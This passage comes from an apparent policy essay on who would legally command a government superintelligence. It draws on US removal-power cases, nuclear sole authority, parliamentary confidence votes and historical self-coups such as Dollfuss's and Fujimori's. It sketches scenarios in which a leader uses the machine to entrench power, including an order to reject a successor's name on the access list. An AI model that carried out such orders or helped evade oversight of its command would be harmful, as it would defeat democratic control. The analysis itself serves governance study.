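Congress would keep considerable power over the agency's design. It could refuse to fund the machine or forbid particular uses of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other options, including requiring the Senate to confirm more officials, setting a minimum number of members for a decision, and requiring more than a bare majority. If changing the access list took four of five votes and no party could hold more than three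 seats, a president who dismissed the two opposition members would have only three votes, too few to change it. But if shutting the machine down also took four votes, the same dismissals would prevent a shutdown.

Congress is much less likely to be able to control the access list itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Court struck down a procedure that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), it held that Congress may not reserve for itself the power to remove an officer who executes the laws, except by impeachment. By the same reasoning, a congressional committee probably could not strike a name from the list of people who command a superintelligence used to execute the laws.

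Congress could name the authorised offices in a statute and amend it later, but the president could veto the amendment. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, while removing a president from office takes a simple majority in the House and two thirds of the Senate. Congress would therefore need fewer votes to remove the president from office than to take the presidency off the list over a veto. It could avoid this problem by making the president's authority expire every year, so that the president would need Congress to pass a new statute to keep it.

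Congress could also have its own superintelligence. The Supreme Court accepted in *Slaughter* that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. That would probably cover a machine that only investigated and gave advice, but Congress could not lawfully use it to enforce anything.

### A superintelligence under contract

If a private company owned the superintelligence and sold its services to the government, the company's managers would still command it, as they do today's models, and officials could order only what the contract allowed. The president could dismiss the officials who managed the contract, and perhaps cancel it, but could not dismiss the company's chief executive. The removal power covers the executive branch, and the Court noted in *Slaughter* that even organisations chartered by Congress, such as the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University,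 do not necessarily hold executive power.

That protection might end if the company started to govern. If its machine decided which firms to prosecute or who received a pension, a court might find that the company was exercising executive power and require the president to control it. *Slaughter* does not settle this. The answer would probably depend on whether an official made the final decision or merely approved whatever the machine proposed.

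Even without legal authority to command the company, a president now has more ways to pressure it. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and since *Slaughter* the president has been able to remove its members at will. A company that refused to change its access list could face the series of hostile agencies that Gorsuch described. Its managers could resist in court, but they would have to weigh every refusal against the harm it could do the company.

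Congress has more freedom to regulate companies than to constrain the president's subordinates, because a rule for a company does not limit the president's power to remove officials. Congress could license the most powerful systems, set the terms of government contracts, and require companies to keep records that officials cannot alter. It could make it a crime for a company to put any official on an access list without telling Congress. It would still need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, and the Justice Department would have to prosecute offenders.

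### A superintelligence in the armed forces

The president's claim is strongest if the machine belongs to the military, because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. Orders would go from the president through the defence secretary to the officers who operated the machine. The Court decided nothing about soldiers in *Slaughter*, which concerned a civilian regulator. But even Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, accepted that courts could step in if Congress stopped a president from carrying out constitutional functions in areas like war.

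The president can dismiss the defence secretary at will and can relieve any general of command. Expelling a commissioned officer from the service is harder, because a statute requires a court-martial in peacetime. (In *Perkins*, a similar law protected a naval cadet engineer.) The statute would do little to protect the access list. If an officer refused to change the list, the president could give the post to someone else the same day, though the officer would keep their rank and salary.

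Congress would still have its usual powers to make rules for the armed forces and to fund them. The Constitution forbids it to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so a president would have to keep asking Congress for money. Congress could refuse to pay for a military superintelligence, or pay only for one that could not operate inside the United States. It is much less clear whether Congress could tell the commander in chief how to use the superintelligence once a war had begun.

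## The commander in chief and the precedent of nuclear command

The Constitution makes the president "Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy" but does not define what a commander in chief may do. Congress keeps the powers to declare war, to raise and pay for the armed forces, and to make rules for them. For a military superintelligence, the hard cases are laws that fall somewhere between a rule and an order. A law against using the system inside the United States looks like a rule, but a law telling it to spare a particular port in the middle of a war looks much more like command, which belongs to the president.

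Nuclear command is also a precedent for giving a US president sole control of a superintelligence. Since the 1940s, only the president has had the authority to order the use of the country's nuclear weapons. If one person may decide whether to destroy a country, it can seem odd to require a committee to command a superintelligence.

### Youngstown and orders to a military superintelligence

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. His lawyers argued, among other things, that a commander in chief with troops in the field must be able to keep them supplied. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, and he returned the mills. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become more influential than the majority's.

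Jackson argued that a president's power depends partly on what Congress has done. It is greatest when Congress has authorised what the president does, because the president then has the powers of the office plus everything that Congress can delegate. If Congress had declared war and paid for a superintelligence to help fight it, a court would almost certainly uphold a president's order for the machine to disable the enemy's submarines.

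If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden the act, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". He thought the outcome would then depend more on events than on legal theory, and that inaction by Congress might invite the president to go ahead. An order to search the records of every foreign-owned company in American ports could fall into this zone. So could most orders given to a superintelligence in its first years, since Congress can hardly forbid uses that nobody has thought of.

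A president who defies Congress has power "at its lowest ebb", and the act is lawful only if the Constitution gives the president that power and leaves Congress no say over it. Truman lost on this ground, because Congress had passed several statutes on taking over private property and he had used none of them. If a statute barred the military's superintelligence from operating at home, and the president ordered it to read legislators' messages, the president would almost certainly lose too.

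Jackson would also have given a president the widest latitude to command the armed forces against the outside world, but not when the president turned them inward over a labour dispute. A superintelligence would make the boundary between foreign and domestic use harder to find. A machine that defends the electrical grid from foreign hackers has to watch traffic on American networks, and the same traffic could show which journalists a senator talks to. The president could order the machine to analyse that traffic and call the order foreign defence, and few people outside the executive branch would know enough to disagree.

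The outcomes of two recent disputes fit the distinction. In June 2026 both houses of Congress voted to end the war with Iran, which President Trump was fighting without their authorisation. The Senate vote was 50 to 48, with four Republicans in favour, according to Michigan Public's *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war* (2026). The resolution never went to the president for signature. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that its legal force was doubtful because of a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, and that the White House considered the War Powers Act, the 1973 law behind the resolution, unconstitutional. The war continued. At home, by contrast, the Supreme Court had refused in December 2025 to let Trump send National Guard troops into Chicago over Illinois's objections, as The Steady State and Curlee (2026) point out in *Hold Fast*. Illinois could sue because troops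 take time to assemble and are hard to hide. A superintelligence might finish searching a state's computers before the state knew it had a reason to sue.

In *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, former government lawyers Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) argue that a president should need a majority of Congress to start a war, but in practice Congress needs two thirds of both houses to stop one. They support bills that would automatically cut off money for unauthorised hostilities, with a default limit of 20 days for defensive action. The bills would barely affect real emergencies, since 30 of the nearly 40 operations that presidents have reported to Congress as rescues or responses to threats ended within two days.

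A similar funding cut-off for each new kind of operation by a military superintelligence would depend on officials refusing to spend money illegally. It would also have less effect on a machine that was already built and cheap to run than on an army that needs fuel and wages every week.

### Whether Youngstown would protect a private AI company

The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued in 2023 that the steel case would not stop a president from taking partial control of a private company's AI. It proposed that the president put government-paid directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. They would have no vote, but they could read every internal document on AI development and would have some say over whether projects served national security. The president would pass their reports to Congress, and the arrangement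 could lapse after a year. The article distinguishes this plan from Truman's steel seizure because steel never threatened the existence of the state and the AI companies would remain in private hands. It treats the directors' work as collecting intelligence.

That is a reasonable defence of reading documents, but a poor one of taking command. Jackson asked whether Congress had authorised the seizure, not how dangerous steel was. He rejected the idea that an emergency by itself gives a president extra power, partly because such powers would "tend to kindle emergencies". Between the wars, Germany's president could suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement. Governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler had the rights suspended permanently. British ministers also held enormous powers during both world wars, but Parliament had granted those powers and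 could dismiss the ministers. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if somebody other than the executive controls them. By that standard, a president might use a company's superintelligence in an emergency but should not decide who is on its access list or when the emergency is over.

The New Republic answers that Congress could override the president's order. Doing so would require enough votes to overcome a veto. The article also notes that a president might ignore the Supreme Court, as Abraham Lincoln ignored Chief Justice Roger Taney in 1861 when Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend a prisoner's right to challenge detention in court. This is a prediction that the law would fail to stop a takeover, not an argument that the law permits one. It is still worrying, since a president who already commanded a superintelligence would have less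 to fear from a court.

A president who wanted to stay within the law could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute that gives presidents broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic drop limits on military use of its AI system Claude. Anthropic would not allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An analysis in Lawfare found that the act's powers, designed for steel mills and tank factories, fit a dispute about AI safeguards awkwardly, and that their reach depends on exactly what the government demands.

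If a court decided the act covered such a demand, the president would be acting with Congress's approval, and Jackson's categories would support the takeover. Congress's best protection is that the act expires unless renewed. The extension in force during the dispute ran through September 2026, according to the research institute LawAI.

### How a president orders a nuclear strike

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons rests mainly on policy and on the Commander in Chief Clause. The National Security Council first put it in writing in 1948, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* (Dumbacher) notes that it began partly because Truman wanted to limit his generals' freedom to use the bomb.

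1. Long before a crisis, the president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve. Military planners turn it into strike options, and lawyers check them against the law of armed conflict. A military aide carries a simplified menu of these options in a briefcase known as the football, which is always near the president.
2. If satellites detect a missile launch, officers assess the warning and bring senior officials, and then the president, into an emergency conference. A president who wants to strike first would contact a command centre instead.
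3. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably explain the options. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, may also advise. The president does not have to ask for their advice or follow it.
4. The president reads a code from a card called the biscuit. The code shows that the speaker is the president, but it does not unlock any weapons.
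5. The Pentagon's command centre converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which includes the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. This can take as little as a minute.
6. Launch crews compare the message with codes from their own safes and fire. Land-based missiles can leave two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15. Nobody can call them back.

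A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten of those minutes to understand the warning and decide how to respond.

### What the two-person rule does

The two-person rule, which requires two people to act together at several steps of a nuclear launch, exists to stop a rogue officer from launching without an order. It is not a check on the president, because the people who turn the keys confirm that the order is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise.

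Land-based missiles can be launched even if some officers refuse. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough to launch all 50, so the order could be carried out even if three whole crews refused. Since each crew needs both its officers to vote, one officer in each of four crews could prevent a launch by refusing.

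American military law requires service members to disobey unlawful orders, though refusing a lawful one in wartime can carry the death penalty. A crew in an underground bunker cannot know whether an attack is under way, so it has little basis to judge whether the order is lawful. Knight-Boyle concludes that in practice this safeguard depends on the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told her that he would have asked why the president was calling about nuclear weapons. He could not imagine officers simply carrying out an illegal order, though he conceded that it was theoretically possible.

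Others expect less resistance. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal. Goldsmith, in Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, seriously doubts that subordinates would refuse. He points out that government lawyers approved attacks on suspected drug boats after accepting without question the president's claim that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels.

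The law also gives a president wide discretion during a war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it demonstrably saved 170 million Americans. An officer who doubted such a calculation would need independent information to challenge it, and might have none if a superintelligence under the president's command supplied both the attack warning and the casualty estimates.

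### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Senior officials have reportedly tried twice to put themselves between a president and the nuclear forces. In 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger is said to have told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a nuclear order from Nixon. In another version, he told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to check with him before acting on any military order from the president. Goldsmith calls the historical record "contested". Knight-Boyle presents the nuclear version as fact, but her source is Schlesinger's obituary in *The New York Times*, published 40 years later.

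The evidence from the end of Trump's first term is much better, because the main participant discussed it in public. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was worried about Trump's behaviour, particularly after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He asked officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a launch order. He also phoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. Milley defended his actions before a House committee that September. In a memorandum to Congress, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, he described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but not of the "chain of command". His job was to help authenticate an order and make sure the president understood its consequences.

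Milley therefore did not claim a veto. Knight-Boyle adds that officers would have had no duty to obey either man's instruction, and that the two men might not have been able to stop a launch after learning of it. Their intervention might still have allowed time for an argument. But the president could have dismissed both men, and their successors might not have repeated the instructions.

### Proposals for a second official and the law today

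Recent bills in Congress mostly concern a first strike, when there may be time to consult. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve such a strike. One from Representative Scott Peters would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that the order is valid and lawful. Peters argues in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person* (2026) that this requirement would prevent a reckless strike without weakening the country's defences. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose that, except during an enemy attack, the defence secretary should confirm that an order is valid and the attorney general should confirm that it is legal.

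None of these proposals is law. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule a president's nuclear order, and the law of armed conflict is the only legal barrier to a first strike. In a poll that Dumbacher cites, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but few members of Congress have signed on to the bills. Supporters of reform argue that if Congress can refuse to provide nuclear weapons at all, it can set conditions on their use. Opponents reply that deciding how to use the country's weapons is the commander in chief's role.

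Knight-Boyle takes the practical objections seriously. Officials might disagree about whether an attack had begun. The second official might be dead or out of reach, or might disagree with the president until it was too late to respond. A defence secretary is also unelected and owes the job to the president they are supposed to check. Knight-Boyle reluctantly concludes that sole authority may be the best way to control nuclear weapons for as long as they exist.

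Most of these objections depend on a shortage of time, and few orders to a superintelligence would be that urgent. But the objection that the president appoints the second official would still apply in full. If the president wanted the superintelligence to audit every federal judge's taxes, a loyal attorney general could approve the audit in minutes.

Britain and France have made broadly the same choice as the United States. In Britain the prime minister alone can authorise a nuclear launch, and in France the decision belongs to the president. Neither needs a vote in parliament. Each new British prime minister also writes letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Since three countries with such different constitutions have all given the decision to one person, the reason probably has more to do with the weapons than with any theory of executive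 power.

### How far the nuclear analogy holds

No American president has used nuclear weapons to seize power at home, which shows that a democracy can give one person immense destructive power for nearly eighty years and survive. But nuclear weapons are almost useless for a self-coup. A president cannot use them to arrest judges, collect taxes, persuade voters or pay pensions. Few people would believe a president who threatened to bomb an American city, because the bombing would destroy part of what the president wanted to rule.

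Sole authority has also never had a real test. Strictly speaking, no president has ever launched a nuclear weapon under it. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the 1945 directive to bomb Japan, and Knight-Boyle argues that Truman, who could have stopped the bombing, inherited the decision more than he made it. He took control that August, after the first bombs had fallen. As far as the public knows, no officer has ever had to decide whether to refuse a president's order to launch.

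A president could use a superintelligence many times a day, in domestic as well as foreign affairs. In January, the president might ask it which officials were leaking secrets. In March, it might rank prosecutors by how quickly they followed instructions, and in June it might draft reasons for dismissing the slowest. An order to launch missiles gives officers an obvious moment to refuse, but these orders would not, because each would look like management. Nuclear orders also need people to carry them out, whereas a superintelligence might carry out even an unlawful order without anyone but the president involved, unless its designers had built it to refuse.

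The analogy to nuclear command works best for an attack that leaves only minutes to respond. It supports letting one elected leader, rather than a general, choose among defensive options that planners and lawyers have already reviewed. It gives no reason to let that leader command the superintelligence alone outside such an attack.

The biscuit, the card that carries the president's nuclear code, is also worth copying because it ties command to an office. A machine at the National Security Agency generates the code, and an outgoing president's code stops working at noon on inauguration day. But the agency is part of the executive branch, and a superintelligence, unlike a missile, could help a defeated president stay in office. Someone outside that branch would therefore have to update the superintelligence's access list.

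## Prime ministers: command that depends on parliament's confidence

A US president's term ends on a fixed date, but a prime minister has no fixed term and could lose command of a superintelligence at almost any time. Keir Starmer won Britain's July 2024 general election in a landslide and left office two years later, although the next election was not due until 2029. Lawless (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade* that Burnham took over on 20 July 2026 because the governing Labour Party had changed its leader.

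### How a prime minister loses command

A government has parliament's confidence if a majority of members will keep it in office. A British government that loses a confidence vote in the House of Commons must by convention resign or seek an election, according to the Institute for Government, a London research organisation. This last happened in 1979, when James Callaghan's government lost by 311 votes to 310.

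Parties remove British prime ministers far more often than the Commons does. Of the six who left between 2016 and 2026, only Rishi Sunak lost a general election, and none lost a confidence vote. David Cameron resigned after losing the referendum on European Union membership, and the other four resigned after losing the support of their own party. Burnham was the only candidate to replace Starmer, and 379 of the 403 Labour members of the Commons nominated him. In practice, a few hundred members of the prime minister's own party in the Commons are best placed to take a superintelligence away from a British prime minister. They will probably act against a prime minister who looks likely to lose the next election, but they have much less reason to act against one who is dangerous and popular.

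The prime minister chairs the cabinet, a group of senior ministers who share responsibility for what the government does. Each minister must defend its decisions in public or resign, and all of them can lose their jobs if it loses a confidence vote. They therefore have good reason to care what the prime minister orders. In July 2022 Boris Johnson agreed to step down after ministerial resignations that the Institute for Government calls record-breaking.

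But the prime minister appoints and dismisses ministers, and does not always consult them. In August 2019, Johnson advised the Queen to suspend Parliament and only then held a cabinet meeting by conference call. According to the minutes, he wanted ministers "brought up to speed". A minister who learned of an order to a superintelligence in this way could resign in protest, but the machine might already have carried it out.

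### Asking Parliament before using force

British prime ministers direct the armed forces under the royal prerogative, powers that come from the Crown rather than an Act of Parliament. Ministers use them on the monarch's behalf, and the prime minister has the final say. The Ministry of Defence has told Parliament that the government is not legally required to seek its approval before deploying troops. Unless a new law provided otherwise, a prime minister could probably use the prerogative to order a military superintelligence to attack another country without Parliament's approval.

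Politics has sometimes limited prime ministers where the law does not. Tony Blair let the Commons vote before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in 2011 the government accepted a convention that members should be able to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. In August 2013 the Commons rejected David Cameron's plan to intervene in Syria by 285 votes to 272. No prime minister had lost a vote on military action since Lord North in 1782, the political scientist James Strong notes in *Does Parliament decide on war?* (2023). Cameron accepted the result, though he could legally have gone ahead.

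In April 2018 Theresa May ordered a very similar operation in Syria without a vote. She told MPs that the decision was hers and that their job was to hold her to account afterwards. *‘Unconventional Practices’*, from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that the convention is only a practice. Blair and Cameron held votes because their parties or coalitions were divided, while later prime ministers who expected to win a vote saw no need to hold one.

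The 2026 war with Iran bears this out. Starmer at first refused to let American aircraft attack from British bases, then on 1 March allowed them to strike Iranian missile sites. He told the Commons that it would not vote because the action was defensive, according to PoliticsHome's *Keir Starmer Says UK Not Joining US And Israel "Offensive Strikes"* (2026). Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) warned that the distinction between defensive and offensive action may be unrealistic in a theatre of war. Ministers and security officials agreed to continue the policy shortly before Burnham took office, and he endorsed it within days, according to i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran* (2026). MPs could not question him in the Commons until 1 September, six weeks after he became prime minister, according to Naharnet's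 *UK leader Burnham faces lawmakers for first time since taking office* (2026).

Prime ministers have claimed exceptions to the convention of seeking parliamentary approval for military action. These cover emergencies, secret operations, defensive action and anything short of a large deployment of ground troops. A cyberattack by a superintelligence could easily fit all four. A UK backbench bill, the *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, proposed to make approval compulsory, including for other countries' use of British bases. RUSI doubts that such laws achieve much, because a government with a majority united enough to ignore the convention could also repeal the law.

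In 2019, a UK House of Commons committee concluded that the power to deploy military forces should stay with the government, which can use it only while it keeps the confidence of the Commons. On this view, Parliament controls who gives the orders but leaves the orders themselves to that person. This check works only if members can meet to withdraw their confidence.

### The prorogation ruling of 2019

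Prorogation ends a session of Parliament. Until the next session begins, neither House can debate, pass laws or hold a confidence vote, but the government keeps nearly all its powers. In August 2019 Johnson advised the Queen to prorogue Parliament from mid-September until 14 October. Parliament lost five of the eight weeks before Britain was due to leave the European Union, at a time when most members opposed leaving without an agreement.

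In *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019), all eleven UK Supreme Court justices who heard the case ruled against Boris Johnson's prorogation, or suspension, of Parliament. They held that a prorogation is unlawful if it stops Parliament from doing its constitutional work without a reasonable justification. Johnson's only evidence was a memorandum about preparing a new programme of laws, and that preparation normally takes four to six days. The justices declared the prorogation void, and members returned the next day.

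The ruling protects confidence votes, since a prime minister cannot lawfully avoid one by suspending Parliament for as long as he likes. But it came 27 days after Johnson announced his plan, when Parliament had already been suspended for two weeks. The ruling was also hard to predict, because England's High Court had decided that the question was political and that judges had no standard for answering it. The justices welcomed the promise from Johnson's lawyers that he would comply, but they had no obvious means of forcing a prime minister who refused.

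Johnson's lawyers argued that no government could keep Parliament closed for long, because it would need Parliament's consent to raise money and maintain an army. The UK Supreme Court answered that these constraints offered "scant reassurance". They would offer even less if the prime minister had a superintelligence to do the army's work.

### What a disciplined majority allows

A prime minister who controls the Commons may have no reason to close it. A US president often faces a House or Senate led by the other party, and US courts can strike down a statute, whereas British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year, and no monarch has refused to approve one since 1708.

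Parliament can also legislate fast. In September 2019 a bill to prevent Britain from leaving the European Union without an agreement passed all its Commons stages on a Wednesday and became law the following Monday, although the government opposed it. A government with firm majorities in both Houses could move at the same speed. If a statute made a senior judge responsible for a superintelligence's access list, the prime minister could use a new law to transfer the list to Downing Street legally within a week. As Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán used legislation to weaken checks on his power.

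Majorities are less obedient than this suggests. Cameron lost the 2013 vote even though his party managers had told members how to vote, and Starmer's landslide did not save him. Members rebel when they expect to lose their seats or when enough colleagues will join them. A prime minister with a superintelligence could ask it which members were wavering and what would win each of them back.

### Prime ministers who seized power

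A prime minister who expects to lose parliament's support also has a motive to act against it first. Engelbert Dollfuss, the chancellor of Austria, governed in 1933 with a majority of one. On 4 March, during a dispute over a vote on a railway strike, the lower house's three presiding officers all resigned, and nobody left had clear authority to close the sitting or call another. Dollfuss announced that parliament had eliminated itself and ruled by decree under an emergency law from the First World War. When one of the presiding officers tried to resume the sitting on 15 March, Dollfuss sent the police to stop it. President Wilhelm Miklas could have dismissed him but did not. In February 1934 the army and right-wing militias defeated the Social Democrats, who had taken up arms.

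In early 1934 Konstantin Päts was prime minister of Estonia and acting head of state until an election due in April. A far-right veterans' movement seemed likely to win it. On 12 March he declared a state of emergency and put General Johan Laidoner in charge of the armed forces, and the police arrested the movement's leaders. Parliament approved the state of emergency. The government postponed the elections. In October, after members of parliament began to criticise it, the government closed the session and did not call another.

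Latvia's prime minister, Kārlis Ulmanis, carried out a self-coup in one night. On 15 May 1934 soldiers and the *Aizsargi*, a volunteer home guard, occupied the parliament and other important buildings in Riga. Ulmanis suspended parliament, banned political parties and gave the cabinet the power to make laws. President Alberts Kviesis stayed in office until his term ended in 1936, when Ulmanis also became president.

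In Uganda, Prime Minister Milton Obote faced an inquiry in February 1966 into allegations that he and Idi Amin, the army's deputy commander, had profited from smuggled gold. Police arrested five of his ministers during a cabinet meeting. Obote then suspended the constitution and took the powers of the president, Mutesa II, who was also king of Buganda, the country's largest kingdom. In April, with troops around the building, members of parliament approved a new constitution they had not read, and Obote became executive president. Amin's soldiers stormed Mutesa's palace in May. Uganda's High Court later accepted the new order as lawful.

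Leabua Jonathan, the prime minister of Lesotho, lost the general election of January 1970, in which the opposition appears to have won 36 of the 60 seats. He annulled it, suspended the constitution and jailed the opposition's leaders, so the new parliament never met. Lesotho had no army, and the paramilitary police, which still had British officers, obeyed Jonathan. He put King Moshoeshoe II under house arrest and then sent him into exile.

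In a parliamentary system the head of state usually appoints the prime minister, so a successor needs the head of state's recognition. Miklas and Kviesis stayed in office but did nothing effective, Obote and Jonathan used force against their kings, and Päts was himself acting as head of state. These cases show that a confidence vote protects a country only if police and soldiers let members into parliament. They are poor evidence that a British prime minister would succeed in a self-coup, because all five democracies were young, and Lesotho had been independent for less than four years.

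### Linz, Cheibub and the fragility of presidential systems

Juan Linz, a political scientist at Yale, nevertheless thought parliamentary systems safer. In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), he argued that when voters elect a president and a legislature separately, both can claim to speak for the people, and no democratic principle decides between them. The army may then be tempted to settle the dispute. Fixed terms make this worse, since a country with a failing president must usually wait for the term to end or break the rules. A parliamentary system can replace the leader and carry on, as Britain did in July 2026.

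In *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), José Antonio Cheibub attributes the shorter lives of presidential democracies to earlier military rule rather than to presidentialism. He calculated that between 1946 and 2002 presidential democracies lasted about 24 years on average and parliamentary ones about 58, which seems to support Linz. But many presidential democracies, especially in Latin America, followed military dictatorships, and democracies with that history tend to collapse whichever system they adopt. Once he took this into account, the form of government made no significant difference to survival. He also found that presidents often build coalitions, and that deadlock with the legislature was rarer and less likely to end democracy than Linz supposed.

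Cheibub better explains why democracies fail in general, but his count includes military coups, and a superintelligence under the head of government's command raises the narrower question of leaders who seize power from within. The easy dismissal central to Linz's argument lets parliament remove a dangerous prime minister early, but it also gives prime ministers like Obote more frequent reasons to panic. If Cheibub is right that an army's habits matter more than the constitution, past survival rates are a weak guide for either system, because a superintelligence that obeyed whoever was on its access list would not have an army's habits.

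### A lost confidence vote at 10 p.m.

Suppose a British prime minister who commands a superintelligence loses a confidence vote. Catherine Haddon explains in *Labour leadership uncertainty highlights growing ignorance about the UK's constitution* that Britain has no acting prime ministers, and that the holder keeps the office until resigning. No written law compels a resignation, and no monarch has dismissed a prime minister since 1834, according to the New Statesman's *If the government loses a confidence vote*. If the access list names the office, the superintelligence will keep obeying the defeated prime minister, which is sensible for a few hours because an enemy might attack that night.

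If the opposition can form a government, the parties must work out who has the confidence of the Commons and tell the King. The prime minister then goes to the palace to resign, and the King appoints the successor. Somebody must then inform the machine, and the whole handover could be finished by lunchtime. Suppose this is the job of the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, who confirms the appointment with the palace, cancels the old prime minister's credentials and issues new ones. To check the change, the new prime minister gives a harmless test order, which the machine should obey, and the old one gives another, which it should refuse.

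A prime minister's departure could also take weeks. Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026 and stayed until 20 July (Xinhua, *Starmer tenders resignation to King Charles III*, 2026). A prime minister who loses a confidence vote may instead ask for a general election. Callaghan lost his vote on 28 March 1979 and remained in office until 4 May. During a campaign, the Commons has no members to supervise the government, which by convention avoids major new decisions. The superintelligence would follow that convention only if its instructions included it.

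The handover becomes much harder if the loser disputes the result. In October 2018 Sri Lanka's president dismissed the prime minister, Ranil Wickremesinghe, and appointed Mahinda Rajapaksa. Parliament passed a vote of no confidence in Rajapaksa, but he refused to accept it. Both men claimed the office for seven weeks, until the courts had ruled. Civil servants can stall during such a dispute, but a machine that receives two contradictory orders needs a rule for choosing between them. British ministers have declined to write rules that detailed. When the minister Thomas-Symonds was asked whether a prime minister who lost his own seat would remain in office, he replied that it was neither possible nor desirable to set out how the conventions work in every scenario (*Prime Minister*, 2026).

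Germany avoids some of this uncertainty. Its parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote, as it did in 1982 when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt, so it is clear whose name belongs on the list. The drawback is that a chancellor whom most members want to remove keeps command as long as they cannot agree on a replacement.

Neither system helps if the prime minister acts before the vote. At 9 p.m., an hour before a vote they expect to lose, the prime minister might order the machine to treat any change to its access list over the next month as a cyberattack. The order would look like routine security. When the cabinet secretary entered the successor's name the next morning, the machine would reject it. This works only if the prime minister controls who can give the machine orders. If somebody outside the government controls that, the machine should refuse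 the 9 p.m. order and could alert that person before the vote.

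## Fujimori's self-coup in Peru, 1992

In April 1992, after Alberto Fujimori had closed Peru's Congress by force, Congress swore in the first vice president, Máximo San Román, as president, but the army kept obeying Fujimori. A lawful successor whose orders a superintelligence rejected would be in much the same position. Fujimori had no superintelligence to carry out his orders, so he needed many people to help him or at least not to interfere.

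### A president without a party

Fujimori was a former university rector who had never held elected office when he won the presidency in 1990. His party had 32 of the 180 seats in the Chamber of Deputies and 14 of the 60 elected seats in the Senate. Inflation was above 7,000% that year. Mauceri's *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru* reports that real wages had fallen below 40% of their 1980 level and that tax revenue had dropped by more than half during the decade.

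The state was also losing a war against Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency that had been fighting it since 1980. The *Informe Final* of the truth commission (Comisión de la Verdad y Reconciliación) puts the most likely number of people killed by 2000 at 69,280. The armed forces were in poor shape to respond. A Peruvian general earned a quarter of what a Chilean one did, and the services distrusted each other. When insurgents attacked the town of Uchiza in 1989, the police post there repeatedly called for help from an army base ten minutes away by helicopter, but the army refused and the post fell.

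Fujimori blamed Congress for obstructing his economic programme. Congress did resist his austerity measures, but it had also repeatedly let him legislate by decree, and he had enacted 158 laws this way. Its committees were meanwhile uncovering human rights abuses by the security forces. Cameron argues in *The Dilemmas of Democratization in the Andes* that Fujimori wanted impunity for himself and his allies in the army. A decree Fujimori issued in May 1992 supports this. It abolished the crime of forced disappearance, which had carried at least 15 years in prison for officials. He restored the offence in July.

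### Montesinos and the army

Fujimori's link to the army was Vladimiro Montesinos, a former officer. The army had discharged him on charges of selling secrets to the United States, and he had then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. He had no formal post at first, but he attended every meeting on defence and soon ran the national intelligence service. McMillan and Zoido's *How to Subvert Democracy* cites a Peruvian analyst's view that Montesinos brought together an army and a president that were both weak, the army because it lacked prestige and the president because he had no party.

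Within weeks of taking office, Fujimori dismissed the police commanders his predecessor, Alan García, had appointed. Over the next year he retired hostile military commanders, including the head of the navy, and promoted friendlier officers. In December 1991 he gave command of the army to General Nicolás de Bari Hermoza Ríos, who kept it for more than six years. Soldiers also took over work the police normally did. During 1991 they guarded prisons, painted over insurgent slogans in universities and went with tax inspectors to close down street vendors. These changes started rumours of a self-coup, which the government denied.

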